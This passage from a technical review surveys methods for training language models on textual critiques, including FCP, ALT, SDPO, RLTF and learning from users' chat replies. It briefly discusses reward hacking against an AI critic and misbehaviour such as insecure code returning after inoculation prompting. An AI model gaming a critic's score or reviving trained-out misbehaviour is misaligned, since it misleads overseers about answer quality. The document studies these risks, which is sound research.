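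Training the model in the opposite direction, to predict the critique from the answer, reduced its mathematics average to 9.1%, far below the untrained model's, possibly because the model was no longer practising answers. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added critique prediction to reinforcement learning, and its model's accuracy on a logic puzzle rose from 35% to 88%.

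### What the model does with praise and criticism

Luo and colleagues tested how much the feedback in the prompt mattered on 500 mathematics problems. The untrained model solved 63.8% of them.

| Feedback in the prompt | Correct | Answers containing code | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, clear and concise | 68.5% | 22.7% | 605 |
| Incoherent, incomplete and unfocused | 17.1% | 55.6% | 1,442 |
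| Correct but verbose | 61.1% | 46.3% | 722 |
| Correct, with superfluous code | 53.9% | 74.3% | 659 |

The model had learned to follow the feedback. But praise raised its accuracy by only 5 points over the untrained model, while harsh criticism lowered it by 47.

The second number is a concern for alignment. A model trained on harmful answers paired with criticism might produce harmful answers for anyone who puts that criticism in the prompt. The reasoning experiments did not test this, but research on inoculation prompting offers related evidence. In that method, developers train a model on unwanted behaviour under an instruction that asks for it, so that the behaviour becomes rarer without the instruction. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that the behaviour was still fairly easy to bring out. Models trained this way on insecure code could show broader misbehaviour even when the system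 prompt was "You write secure code". *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts brought such behaviour back most strongly when they put the model in an internal state similar to the one during training. Similar wording was a poorer predictor, so blocking particular phrases may not be enough.

The online stage also became unstable when the pool of praise included comments about length. When the prompt called for a concise answer, the model wrote a short one, the critic praised it for being short, and training made short answers even more likely. Average length kept falling and the loss became erratic. Removing comments about length from the pool stopped the decline, and answers grew longer as training continued.

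GPT-5-nano eventually scored FCP's answers lower than GRPO's, although the two methods were about equally accurate. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that FCP avoids reward hacking, which means raising the score without improving the answer. However, the critic also judged clarity and rigour, so GRPO's answers may have been better in ways that accuracy does not measure.

### ALT: toxicity, summaries and dialogue

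Abadal Lloret and colleagues had already applied the idea to alignment in 2024, in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*. Their method, ALT, trains the model on answers with short labels in front. From the second round on, the model writes new answers with the best label in its prompt, receives labels for them, and trains again. The loss is FCP's plus a term that encourages varied answers and, in the toxicity experiment, a KL penalty.

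In that experiment, GPT-2 continued pieces of text chosen to provoke toxic language. Google's Perspective API scored the continuations for toxicity, and the researchers divided the scores into five groups labelled from "very toxic" to "nontoxic". The highest score among 25 continuations of each prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.527 before training and 0.082 after it. Quark, a similar method that marks the groups with new tokens instead of words, reached 0.148, which suggests that it helped to use labels whose meaning the model had already learned.

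PPO's toxicity score of 0.218 came from earlier work, before Google updated the scorer. When the researchers measured Quark again after the update, its score fell from 0.196 to 0.148, so part of ALT's lead over PPO may come from the update. The researchers also report that the KL penalty kept the model from achieving low toxicity by writing gibberish.

For summaries of Reddit posts, the labels ran from "Horrible" to "Excellent" and came from a reward model trained on human comparisons. GPT-4 preferred ALT's summaries to PPO's half the time, even though ALT's were about a third shorter. Quark won 36% of its comparisons with PPO. ALT used 19,000 training prompts and PPO used 116,000, but ALT generated 96 summaries for each prompt, so it did not necessarily use less computation.

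In both experiments, the labels contained less information than the scores they were based on. The experiments show that a model can learn from words, but not that it can do so without a scorer.

The dialogue experiment instead used GPT-3.5-Turbo as a prompted judge, both to supply the training labels and to measure the result. It gave each answer one of four labels, from "Harmful" to "Harmless and very helpful". Over 20 rounds, the number of answers with the best label rose by 49% and the number labelled harmful fell by 50%, which brought the model close to one trained with DPO.

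In one published example, a user asked what to put in a sister's shampoo bottle as a prank. The trained model said it was sorry to hear that, assumed the user was in a difficult situation, and asked for more details. The judge's instructions gave a request for more details as an example of a "very helpful" answer, and the model may have learned to ask for them whatever the question.

The researchers also let GPT-3.5-Turbo write its own comments of up to ten words on summaries. This was the closest test to learning from critiques, and it failed. After six rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to those of the starting model 51% of the time and to PPO's 33% of the time. GPT-3.5-Turbo had sometimes written contradictory comments on the same summary. FCP later succeeded with free-form comments, but on problems where the critic had access to the correct answer. Neither set of experiments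 shows that free-form critiques work for goals such as harmlessness, which have no answer key.

### When praise is rare or mistaken

Conditioning on praise works best when the training data contain a lot of praise. In reinforcement learning, *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) found that the requested reward has to occur in the data. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) adds that standard versions of the method do no better than the best attempt in the data.

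Luo and colleagues hope that a model trained on critiques can combine qualities it has only seen separately. An image generator trained on pictures of bananas and of surfers can draw a surfing banana. Similarly, a model that has seen one program described as correct but slow, and another as fast but faulty, might write a correct and fast one when the prompt describes such a program. Their experiments did not test this. Half of the answers in the offline stage were correct, so the model had already seen many answers praised.

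Russo (2026) calculated how much exact conditioning can raise the success rate in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*. For a single choice, the relative gain equals the variance of the options' success rates divided by the square of their mean. In the example with A and B, the chance of praise rises from 38% to 58%, a relative gain of 52%. But if two equally common options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, the method barely changes the policy, even though the second option is always the better choice. The overall success rate rises only from 50% to 50.005%.

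Excellent answers can also remain rare after conditioning on praise. Suppose one answer in a thousand is excellent and always draws praise, while the others draw it one time in ten. Conditioning on praise makes the excellent answer ten times as likely, which raises its probability to only 1%. Under the ideal assumptions used earlier, a second pass would raise it to 9% and a third to 50%. This is a good argument for the online stage, provided the model writes the excellent answer often enough for the critic to see it.

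All of these gains are in the critic's praise, which may differ from quality. Russo proves that exact conditioning never lowers the success rate it conditions on, but it can lower true quality if the criterion for success is wrong. The outcome depends on how strongly the criterion separates the options and on whether the options it favours tend to be better. In one simulation, a stricter threshold for success improved the true result at first, but beyond a certain point worsened it by favouring options with erratic results over one that was reliably good. Asking a model for the highest possible praise could similarly favour answers that the critic occasionally overrates.

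Luo and colleagues require only that the feedback be "non-deceptive", but an honest critic can be mistaken. Suppose B is the better answer and the model gives it 30% of the time, but the critic is impressed by A's confident tone and praises A 80% of the time and B 20%. Conditioning on praise then lowers B's share to 10%, and a second pass lowers it to 3%. More data would not help, because the model would only learn the critic's mistake more precisely.

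## Self-distillation: the model that sees the critique teaches the model that does not

Unlike FCP, self-distillation can correct just the word that a critique is about. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues introduced a version called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). The teacher re-scores every token of the student's original answer, so nobody has to write a better one.

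### How SDPO works

1. The model, as the student, writes several answers to a question x.
2. Each answer y receives feedback f, such as the error message from running a program.
3. The same model, as the teacher, takes the question and the feedback and computes next-token probabilities at every position of the student's answer. It writes no answer of its own.
4. Training brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's, and the updated model answers the next batch.

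The loss is

loss = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₍<t₎) )

where y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer before position t. Training treats the teacher's distribution as fixed. Otherwise the model could lower the loss by ignoring the feedback.

The gradient of this loss has the same form as in reinforcement learning, where a number called the advantage sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of a token. In SDPO the advantage is

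A(token) = log [ π(token | x, f, y₍<t₎) / π(token | x, y₍<t₎) ]

In the paper's example, the task is to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. Qwen3-8B answers with `list(range(1, n + 1))`, which includes n because Python's `range` stops one short of its second argument. The feedback is "Don't include n." When Qwen3-8B re-scores its answer with this feedback, the probabilities change at only a few tokens, and these changes show how to change the end of the range.

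Suppose the feedback lowers the probability of a plus sign after `n` from 0.8 to 0.2. The plus sign's advantage is log(0.2/0.8), or −1.39. If a closing bracket is the only alternative, its probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, so its advantage is +1.39. A token whose probability the feedback doesn't change, such as `return`, has an advantage of zero. GRPO, which compares whole answers within a group, would give every token of a failed answer the same negative advantage, including `return`. If all the answers in the group failed, GRPO would have no training signal, but SDPO could still learn from the error messages.

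Re-scoring an answer takes much less time than writing one, because the model can process all positions at once. To save memory, Hübotter and colleagues compare the student and teacher on the student's 100 most probable tokens at each position and treat the rest as one group. They also tested a version that averages the advantages over the whole answer, which makes the signal as coarse as GRPO's. This version did worse than full SDPO but better than GRPO, so both the richer feedback and its precise placement helped.

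SDPO does not train a model to score answers, but its advantages serve as a score for each token. Hübotter and colleagues conclude that any language model given feedback is implicitly a process reward model, which scores each step of an answer.

### Stabilising the teacher

The student and the teacher share weights, so every update also changes the teacher. If an update makes the model worse, the teacher's next targets get worse too. Hübotter and colleagues used programming problems to compare several ways of making the teacher change more slowly.

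| Teacher's weights | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| The student's current weights | 36.1% |
| The initial model's weights, frozen | 48.8% |
| A moving average of the student's weights | 49.3% |
| A mixture that stays close to the initial model | 50.6% |

Training eventually broke down when the teacher used the student's current weights. The moving-average teacher keeps 99% of its old weights at each step and adds 1% of the student's. The results of the three stabilised versions differ by little more than their standard errors, so slowing the teacher's changes mattered much more than how they were slowed. The researchers also replaced the KL divergence with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is symmetric and made training steadier.

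### Results on code and science

The main test was LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming contest problems. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy after generating a quarter as many answers.

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out that training and evaluation used the same 131 problems. Training ran only half of the tests for each problem and evaluation ran all of them, so a program written to pass just the visible tests could still fail. But the result measures how well the model learned these problems, not how well it would solve new ones.

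Hübotter and colleagues also varied what the teacher's prompt contained. The figures are accuracies on the same problems.

| Feedback in the teacher's prompt | Teacher before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|
| Output from running the program | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| A correct program the model wrote in another attempt | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the student's original attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

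With error messages alone, the student reached 39.9%, no better than GRPO's 41.2%, although GRPO trained slightly longer. SDPO's lead came from combining the messages with correct programs. Identifying those programs requires the tests, so the method still depends on a program that checks answers. Adding the original attempt to the prompt made the teacher more likely to repeat it, which reduced the variety of the student's answers.

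SDPO can also run without written feedback. On science questions and a tool-use task, a successful answer from the same group served as feedback for the failed ones. Average accuracy on held-out questions was 70.2% for SDPO and 66.6% for GRPO. SDPO did better in seven of ten comparisons, while GRPO did better on biology with both models and on tool use with one. The only outside information was whether each answer was correct, so SDPO's higher average is evidence for the token-level comparison, not for critiques.

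The gains depended on the size of the model. SDPO beat GRPO clearly with the larger Qwen3 models and slightly with the smaller ones, but did worse than GRPO with the older Qwen2.5-1.5B. A small model makes less use of the information in its prompt, so reassessing an answer helps it less. Mixing the two methods' advantage estimates worked much better than SDPO alone for Qwen3-0.6B, but slightly worse for stronger models.

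### Many rounds on one problem

In another experiment, Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a single problem at a time, updating it after every 16 attempts. They chose nine problems so hard that 64 attempts by the untrained model had less than a 3% chance of producing a solution. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for sampling from the untrained model and 35.6% for keeping the feedback in a long conversation.

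This is better evidence that corrections accumulate than ILF's two- and three-round tests. At the start, the teacher solved almost none of these problems even with feedback in its prompt, so one correction could not have been enough. One problem took SDPO 321 attempts, or about 20 rounds, and neither alternative solved it. SDPO also avoids the length limit of a conversation because it stores each correction in the weights. But the feedback in every round came from running the program, so it stayed accurate no matter how much the model had changed.

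### RLTF: training the first attempt on the second

In reinforcement learning from text feedback (RLTF), introduced by Song and colleagues, the model revises its answer after a critic comments on it, whereas SDPO never asks the model for a better answer. RLTF then trains the model to make the revision more probable as a first answer to the original question.

Ordinary multi-turn reinforcement learning uses the same conversation but rewards each attempt in the context where the model made it. The second attempt's reward changes what the model does when its prompt contains a first answer and a critique, so the model gets better at using critiques. But users usually want a good answer at once, when the prompt contains no critique. Training changes the first attempt mainly through that attempt's own reward, much as it would without the conversation. On a logic puzzle, first-attempt accuracy was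 35.2% after multi-turn GRPO and 37.3% after single-turn GRPO. One exception was a puzzle about grids of zeros and ones, where multi-turn training raised first-attempt accuracy to 95.0%, compared with 12.5% for single-turn training.

RLTF connects the two attempts. If y₁ is the revision and x the original question, the update follows

A · ∇ log π(y₁ | x), with A = R(y₁) − average reward of the first attempts

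RLTF uses no trained reward model, but it still needs a reward R, which comes from an answer key or, for creative writing, from a prompted judge. The reward gives RLTF a safeguard that SDPO lacks. If a bad critique leads to a revision that scores below the average first attempt, A is negative and training makes the revision less probable.

The usual choice would be to subtract the average reward of the second attempts instead, but this removes much of the training signal when the critiques work well. Suppose 95% of revisions are correct and the model writes them in groups of eight. In about 66% of groups, all eight are correct, so each reward equals the average and the group's update is zero, even though the first attempts may still be failing. If only 30% of first attempts succeed, subtracting their average reward gives a correct revision an advantage of 0.7.

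A second difficulty is that the model writes the revision with the critique in its prompt, while training updates its behavior without the critique. Importance sampling, which the derivation of ILF uses, would correct for this exactly, but the weights multiply across tokens and can become extreme in long revisions. If each of 100 tokens is 5% less probable without the critique, the weight is 0.006, and if each is 5% more probable, it is 131. Song and colleagues found that these weights made training unstable and that omitting them worked better, although the update then no longer follows the exact gradient of the reward. ILF is a special case of the same formula, in which correct revisions count as 1 and all others as 0. It did worse than RLTF, partly because it doesn't learn from failed revisions.

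The student was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the table gives scores for its first attempts. Feedback Descent changes the prompt rather than the weights.

| Task | Untrained | GRPO, one turn | GRPO, two turns | Feedback Descent | RLTF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 5.5% | 80.2% |
| Shortest path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 3.5% | 83.0% |
| Maths problems (MATH500) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 41.5% | 54.8% |
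| Stories (LitBench), 1–10 | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.25 | 8.80 |
| Varied writing (WritingBench), 1–10 | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 5.30 | 6.71 |

When Song and colleagues replaced the critiques with a sentence that only marked the answer correct or incorrect, RLTF did worse, so the content of the critiques mattered. The critic was a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, about thirty times the size of the student, so some of the gain may come from the larger model's knowledge, passed on in its critiques. The smaller gain in maths suggests that the critiques help less when the test problems differ from those in training.

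The writing tasks are the closest to alignment because stories have no single correct answer. The researchers trained the model only on LitBench stories and also tested it on WritingBench, which covers other kinds of writing and uses GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. RLTF raised the story score by 4.6 points and the WritingBench score by 1.0. Feedback Descent nearly matched it on stories but fell below the untrained model on WritingBench. The RLTF model evidently learned something that carries over to other tasks and another judge. But language models gave every score, so the results can't distinguish better writing from a style that several such models overrate.

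### How a better teacher can make the student worse

*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) makes two theoretical objections to SDPO and proposes DistIL as a replacement.

Their first objection is that SDPO does not guarantee improvement, even if the feedback makes the teacher better than the student on average. They prove this with an example that has three possible answers. The last two columns of the table show the results of their formulas with a step size of 0.1.

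| Answer | Reward | Student | Teacher | After a reverse-KL step (SDPO) | After a DistIL step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 5% | 30% | 6.3% | 7.5% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 45% | 5% | 38.6% | 41.0% |
| Bad | 0 | 50% | 65% | 55.2% | 51.5% |
| Average reward | | 0.275 | 0.325 | 0.256 | 0.280 |

The student is nine times as likely as the teacher to give the mediocre answer. SDPO's step depends on the logarithm of that ratio, so it mostly takes probability away from the mediocre answer. Much of that probability goes to the bad answer, because the student already gave it often. DistIL's step moves every probability a tenth of the way toward the teacher's, and the average reward rises.

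The loss in this example is temporary. If the teacher stayed fixed and training ran to convergence, the student would match the teacher and earn 0.325. In practice, developers stop earlier, and SDPO's teacher usually changes during training.

The second objection is that SDPO can miss mistakes in early tokens. It compares student and teacher at each position but takes everything before that position as given. If a program's first line commits it to a flawed plan, but the teacher's probabilities differ from the student's only at the tenth line, training corrects the tenth line and not the first.

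To prove that this can matter, Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad construct a two-step task. The model first chooses *a*, *b* or *c*, and only *b* earns a reward. The student and teacher both give each option a probability of 1/3, and they disagree on the second step only if the model chose *a*. SDPO's gradient for the first step is therefore zero, and the average reward stays at 1/3. A gradient that includes later disagreement makes *a* less probable and raises the average reward to 2/5.

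The example proves that SDPO ignores later consequences, but not that accounting for them always helps. The teacher earns only 1/3. The fuller gradient does better because it steers away from disagreement and the reward happens to be elsewhere. If the reward had been for a, the same gradient would have lowered the reward earned to 1/5.

DistIL changes both parts of the method. Its loss is the forward cross-entropy,

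loss = − Σₜ Σᵥ π_teacher(v) · log π_student(v)

where v runs over possible next tokens. It weights each token by the teacher's probability instead of by the log-ratio. A second term carries disagreement back to earlier tokens, so that a token becomes less probable if it tends to lead to positions where student and teacher differ. DistIL can also learn from samples of the teacher's choices alone, which would allow a human expert or an outside model to be the teacher. The researchers prove that a small enough step improves the student, provided the student can move in the teacher's direction and the teacher really is better on average.

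DistIL averaged 76.1% on the science questions with Qwen3-8B, compared with 73.0% for SDPO and 71.1% for GRPO. Its lead over SDPO was smaller on LiveCodeBench, 48.2% to 46.7%. The researchers also collected 738 maths problems, many of which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed in all 512 attempts. GRPO learned nothing from them, as expected. With the reference solutions as feedback, DistIL raised the smaller model's score on the AIME 2025 competition from 50.3% to 55.3%, while SDPO ended at 49.6%. Removing the term for later disagreement lowered accuracy on materials science, which supports the researchers' second objection.

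### Collapse and lost uncertainty

On average, SDPO's answers are less than a third as long as GRPO's, which Hübotter and colleagues regard as a sign of more efficient reasoning. They show an answer from each to a multiple-choice question about how a molecule divides between oil and water. GRPO's answer is 5,549 tokens long, includes "Wait" 25 times, repeats one calculation four times and ends on the wrong option. SDPO's answer is 764 tokens long and correct, but it names a typical range and chooses the only option inside it, which is closer to an educated guess than to a calculation.

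Kim and colleagues found that this confidence can be harmful. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek on 14,000 varied maths problems and put correct solutions in the teacher's prompt. SDPO lowered the model's score on the AIME 2024 competition by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%.

The cause seems to be that a teacher with the solution in its prompt doesn't need to express doubt or check its work. On 100 problems, the model used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" about 183 times per answer without help and about 9 times with the full solution. A student that imitates this teacher's style stops checking its work, even though it doesn't have the solution. Training on 800 correct answers written with the solution in the prompt lowered the AIME 2024 score from 54.8% to 20.2%. Training on 800 correct answers written without it lowered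 the score only to 51.0%.

Kim and colleagues also ran GRPO with a penalty on ten such words. The answers became shorter and less accurate, though the damage was smaller than under SDPO. This is good evidence that the loss of hesitation helps cause the decline.

These results may differ from Hübotter and colleagues' because of how varied the problems are. The chemistry set contains six types of question, and LiveCodeBench has 131 problems that the model sees repeatedly. A model can learn to answer familiar questions without hesitating. When trained on up to 128 maths problems, SDPO also reached high training scores quickly, but its scores on other problems fell.

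The two groups also disagree about whether the teacher should change during training. On code, a slowly updated teacher did slightly better than a frozen one. On maths, Kim and colleagues found that it did worse, because a more confident student becomes a more confident teacher, which makes the next student even more confident. *When Should the Teacher Move?* (2026) recommends freezing the teacher between updates so that it does not pick up every change in the student.

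Several other 2026 papers report failures of self-distillation. In *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?*, Yang, Meng and Wen (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, using a successful attempt as the feedback. The success rate stayed near zero for much of the training, although the teacher often did better than the student. The model had come to reason and search using a few templates that hardly depended on the question. A moving-average teacher partly fixed this, raising the average score from 0.114 to 0.206, but GRPO reached 0.348. Yang and colleagues suggest that a teacher with a successful attempt in its prompt acts as if it had already found the evidence, while the student still has to search for it.

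*Learning from the Self-future* (2026) reports that diffusion language models, which refine a whole text instead of writing it from left to right, can collapse suddenly after reaching peak performance. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) traces the damage to the parts of the reasoning where the student is most uncertain, and anchors them to a reference model. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) also notes that the teacher's signal can degrade late in training, and combines self-distillation with GRPO.

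A model's average accuracy can rise during training even as its chance of solving a problem in several attempts falls. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of self-distillation for maths, cites an experiment in which Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, while its chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. The model became more reliable on its usual solutions but lost some of the rarer ones. The review also reports conflicting evidence on whether self-distillation erases older skills. In Hübotter and colleagues' tests, performance on unrelated tasks fell slightly less with SDPO than with GRPO, but in another study, which trained on several tasks in sequence, self-distillation caused more forgetting.

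### Critiques compared with solutions

Most of these failures occurred when the teacher's prompt contained a full solution or a successful attempt, and critiques may be safer. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compared a teacher prompted with the reference solution to one prompted with a step-by-step critique of the student's own reasoning, written by a separate, frozen model. Accuracy was 5.27 points higher with the critique than with the solution, and 16.11 points higher than with GRPO.

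According to Robert and Qader, the critic copied the student's correct steps word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones. The teacher's probabilities therefore changed mainly where the reasoning had failed, whereas a reference solution changed them at correct steps too. These critiques contained corrected reasoning, so they were closer to edited answers than to comments such as "Don't include n." Still, the comparison supports giving the teacher detailed feedback on the student's own answer rather than a reference solution.

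Robert and Qader propose a general rule, which they take partly from robotics. Extra information in the teacher's prompt helps if the student could work it out from what it will see after training, and harms if the student could only memorise or presuppose it. A critique can also contain the harmful kind of information. In the Python example, the question asked for all numbers from 1 to n, which naturally includes n, but the person who objected wanted n left out. If training moves that correction into the weights, the model may leave out n for the next person, who wants it included.

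### Correctness and values

Nearly all of these experiments measure whether an answer is correct. A failed test is a fact about the program, so it is usually safe to assume that feedback makes the teacher better, but this is less safe when the feedback concerns honesty or tact. Suppose a model warns a user about a drug interaction and the critic replies that the answer should be more reassuring. With that comment in its prompt, the teacher would likely give the warning a lower probability, just as it did with the plus sign, and SDPO's loss does not distinguish the two corrections. RLTF would avoid this only if its judge gave more weight to the warning than the critic did.

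Kim and colleagues warn that training a model to express less uncertainty may lead it to give wrong answers confidently. An accuracy test would not detect this overconfidence if the model also answered more questions correctly.

Hübotter and colleagues leave open whether SDPO can improve alignment in open-ended text, where no program can check the result, though researchers have since applied it to users' replies in ordinary conversation. The original paper's tests on unrelated tasks give reason for caution, because after training on code, Qwen3-8B's creative writing score fell from 13.7 to 11.1 with SDPO and to 10.8 with GRPO.

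## Learning from users' replies in ordinary conversation

In the experiments so far, researchers had to get feedback by hiring annotators, writing principles or running tests. Chatbot users give it unprompted when they point out a mistake, repeat an instruction or ask for a different tone. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) use these replies as the critiques for SDPO.

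As before, the model re-scores its own answer, but the teacher's prompt now includes the user's next message. Nobody labels the message as praise or criticism.

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a YES or NO answer. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." The objection applies only to the words after "YES", so training can make those words less probable without changing the probability of "YES".

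A user's next message often has nothing to do with the model's answer. In another example, the user asks for a short email to a teammate and then asks what 27 times 4 is. That question barely affects how the teacher would write the email, so the advantages are close to zero at every token and the model hardly changes. A change of subject occasionally produced slightly positive advantages, mostly at words the model had been unsure about, so the method can treat moving on as a sign of mild satisfaction. Kleine Buening and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations and did not measure how often irrelevant replies have an effect.

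### Results on logged conversations

The training data came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between volunteers and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Kleine Buening and colleagues mainly used WildFeedback, a subset of about 20,000 conversations that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback, such as complaints and requests for revision. About 6,000 of these had no second user message. The other 14,000 provided about 50,000 interactions, each made up of the conversation so far, an answer and the user's next message.

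OpenAI's models had written the logged answers, so the models in training learned from criticism of answers that were not their own. Correcting for this exactly would require the original models' token probabilities, which the logs do not contain, so the researchers left out the exact correction. Imitating the logged answers does not explain the gains, since fine-tuning Qwen3-4B directly on them lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9% to 18.9%.

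The table gives scores before and after SDPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with a reference answer, and the win rate is adjusted for answer length. GPT-4.1 judges both parts of Arena-Hard. IFEval uses programs to check whether answers follow precise instructions, and MMLU-Pro has an answer key.

| Model | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Arena-Hard, maths and code | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
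|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B, supervised fine-tuning only | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B, after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Only Qwen3-4B's 8-point gain on AlpacaEval is large, and it depends on a model's judgement. Scores on tests marked by programs or answer keys changed by little more than a point, and Qwen3-4B got worse at maths and code. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a simple win rate would have a standard error of up to 1.8 points, and several of the smaller gains could be chance. On IFEval, which has 541 prompts, Qwen3-8B's gain amounts to about six prompts.

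The two Olmo checkpoints help show whether the method relies on earlier preference training. The one without such training gained 0.9 points on AlpacaEval, which is hard to distinguish from no gain. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the signal is weaker in models with less instruction tuning, because the teacher has to understand a complaint and know how to act on it. If so, SDPO is partly putting into the weights a skill that earlier post-training provided. But the checkpoint trained with DPO gained only 1.4 points, so preference training alone cannot explain Qwen3-4B's much larger improvement. These results leave open whether the method works on a model without preference training.

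Selecting the conversations also helped. When trained on 14,000 random WildChat conversations instead of WildFeedback, Qwen3-8B reached 50.7% on AlpacaEval and 84.5% on IFEval, while its maths and code score fell from 14.0% to 13.4%.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) got worse results from the same method in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*. They trained on 15,000 interactions from another selection of WildChat. SDPO lowered Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score from 44.5% to 41.8% and its IFEval score from 82.6% to 79.8%, and both scores also fell for a 14-billion-parameter Mistral model. Li and colleagues were comparing SDPO with their own competing method, and they trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. But the declines held on average over five runs, so the gains in the original paper may depend on the data and the training setup.

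Some conversation logs contain little feedback. *WildReward* (2026) classed about 82% of a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat as neutral and 17% as negative. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found feedback in more than half of the later messages in hand-labelled conversations, but it also counted rephrased requests and requests for missing information as feedback. It is often unclear whether such a message criticises the previous answer or just continues the task, and SDPO leaves that judgement to the teacher.

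### The hidden reward

Kleine Buening and colleagues also relate SDPO to a hidden reward r(x, y), which measures how much the user values answer y to request x. They derive

log [ π(y | x, o) / π(y | x) ] = r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

where o is the user's reply and Z is a normalising term. The left side is SDPO's advantage for a whole answer. The equation holds on average over the replies that the answer might receive, and it needs three assumptions.

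1. **Users choose replies according to reward.** The probability of reply o is p(o | x) · exp(r(x, y, o)) / Z(x, y). Here p(o | x) is how common the reply is for that request whatever the answer, and r(x, y, o) is the reward of replying that way.
2. **An answer's reward is the average reward of the replies it receives.**
3. **The teacher follows Bayes' rule.** It multiplies the original probability of each answer by p(o | x, y) / p(o | x), so an answer becomes more probable if it would have made the reply more likely.

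Substituting the first assumption into the third gives r(x, y, o) − log Z(x, y) for a single reply, and averaging over replies gives the result.

Ordinary user behavior violates the first two assumptions. People write their next message to get something done, so it may contain no feedback on the last answer. Many satisfied users leave without replying. Users may also thank the model for a false answer they believe, or complain about a correct refusal.

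The third assumption conflicts with the water example. "I said YES or NO only" is much more likely to follow the long answer than a bare "YES". By Bayes' rule, the objection should therefore make the long answer more probable, just as putting criticism in FCP's prompt leads the model to produce the kind of answer that draws such criticism. SDPO works because the teacher instead treats the objection as an instruction, which makes the long answer less probable.

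The normalising term causes a further problem because it depends on the answer, whereas the corresponding term in DPO cancels. Suppose a language model gives a good and a bad answer equally often, and thanks and complaints are equally common overall. Thanking the model has a reward of 2 after the good answer and −2 after the bad one, and complaining always has a reward of 0. Users then thank the model for the good answer and complain about the bad one 88% of the time. The average rewards are about 1.8 for the good answer and −0.2 for the bad one, but the average log-ratio is 0.33 for both. A higher log-ratio therefore need not mean a higher reward, even when every assumption holds. Kleine Buening and colleagues call their model highly stylised and offer it as intuition, and the evidence for SDPO has to come from experiments.

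### Adapting to one user

A model that learns from one person's replies can adapt to that person. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this with simulated users. Qwen3-8B replied as someone who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries, and Qwen3-4B learned from those replies. The trained model's summaries beat the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions and more than 95% of the time after 200. This matched or slightly exceeded what Qwen3-4B achieved when its prompt stated the preferences. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed its style.

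They also trained Qwen3-8B on three compatible preferences in turn, with 500 interactions for each. The model kept the earlier preferences as it learned the later ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 simulated the user because smaller models had been unreliable in the role.

These simulated users were unusually helpful. They were instructed to comment only on whether the answer fitted their preferences, and the same model that played the user also judged the results, and was instructed to ignore factual errors. Li and colleagues compared simulated and real feedback in two other datasets. A model judged the user's first reply to be relevant, specific and actionable in 97.0% of simulated tasks but only 50.4% of real ones. Matching the kinds of task narrowed the gap only slightly.

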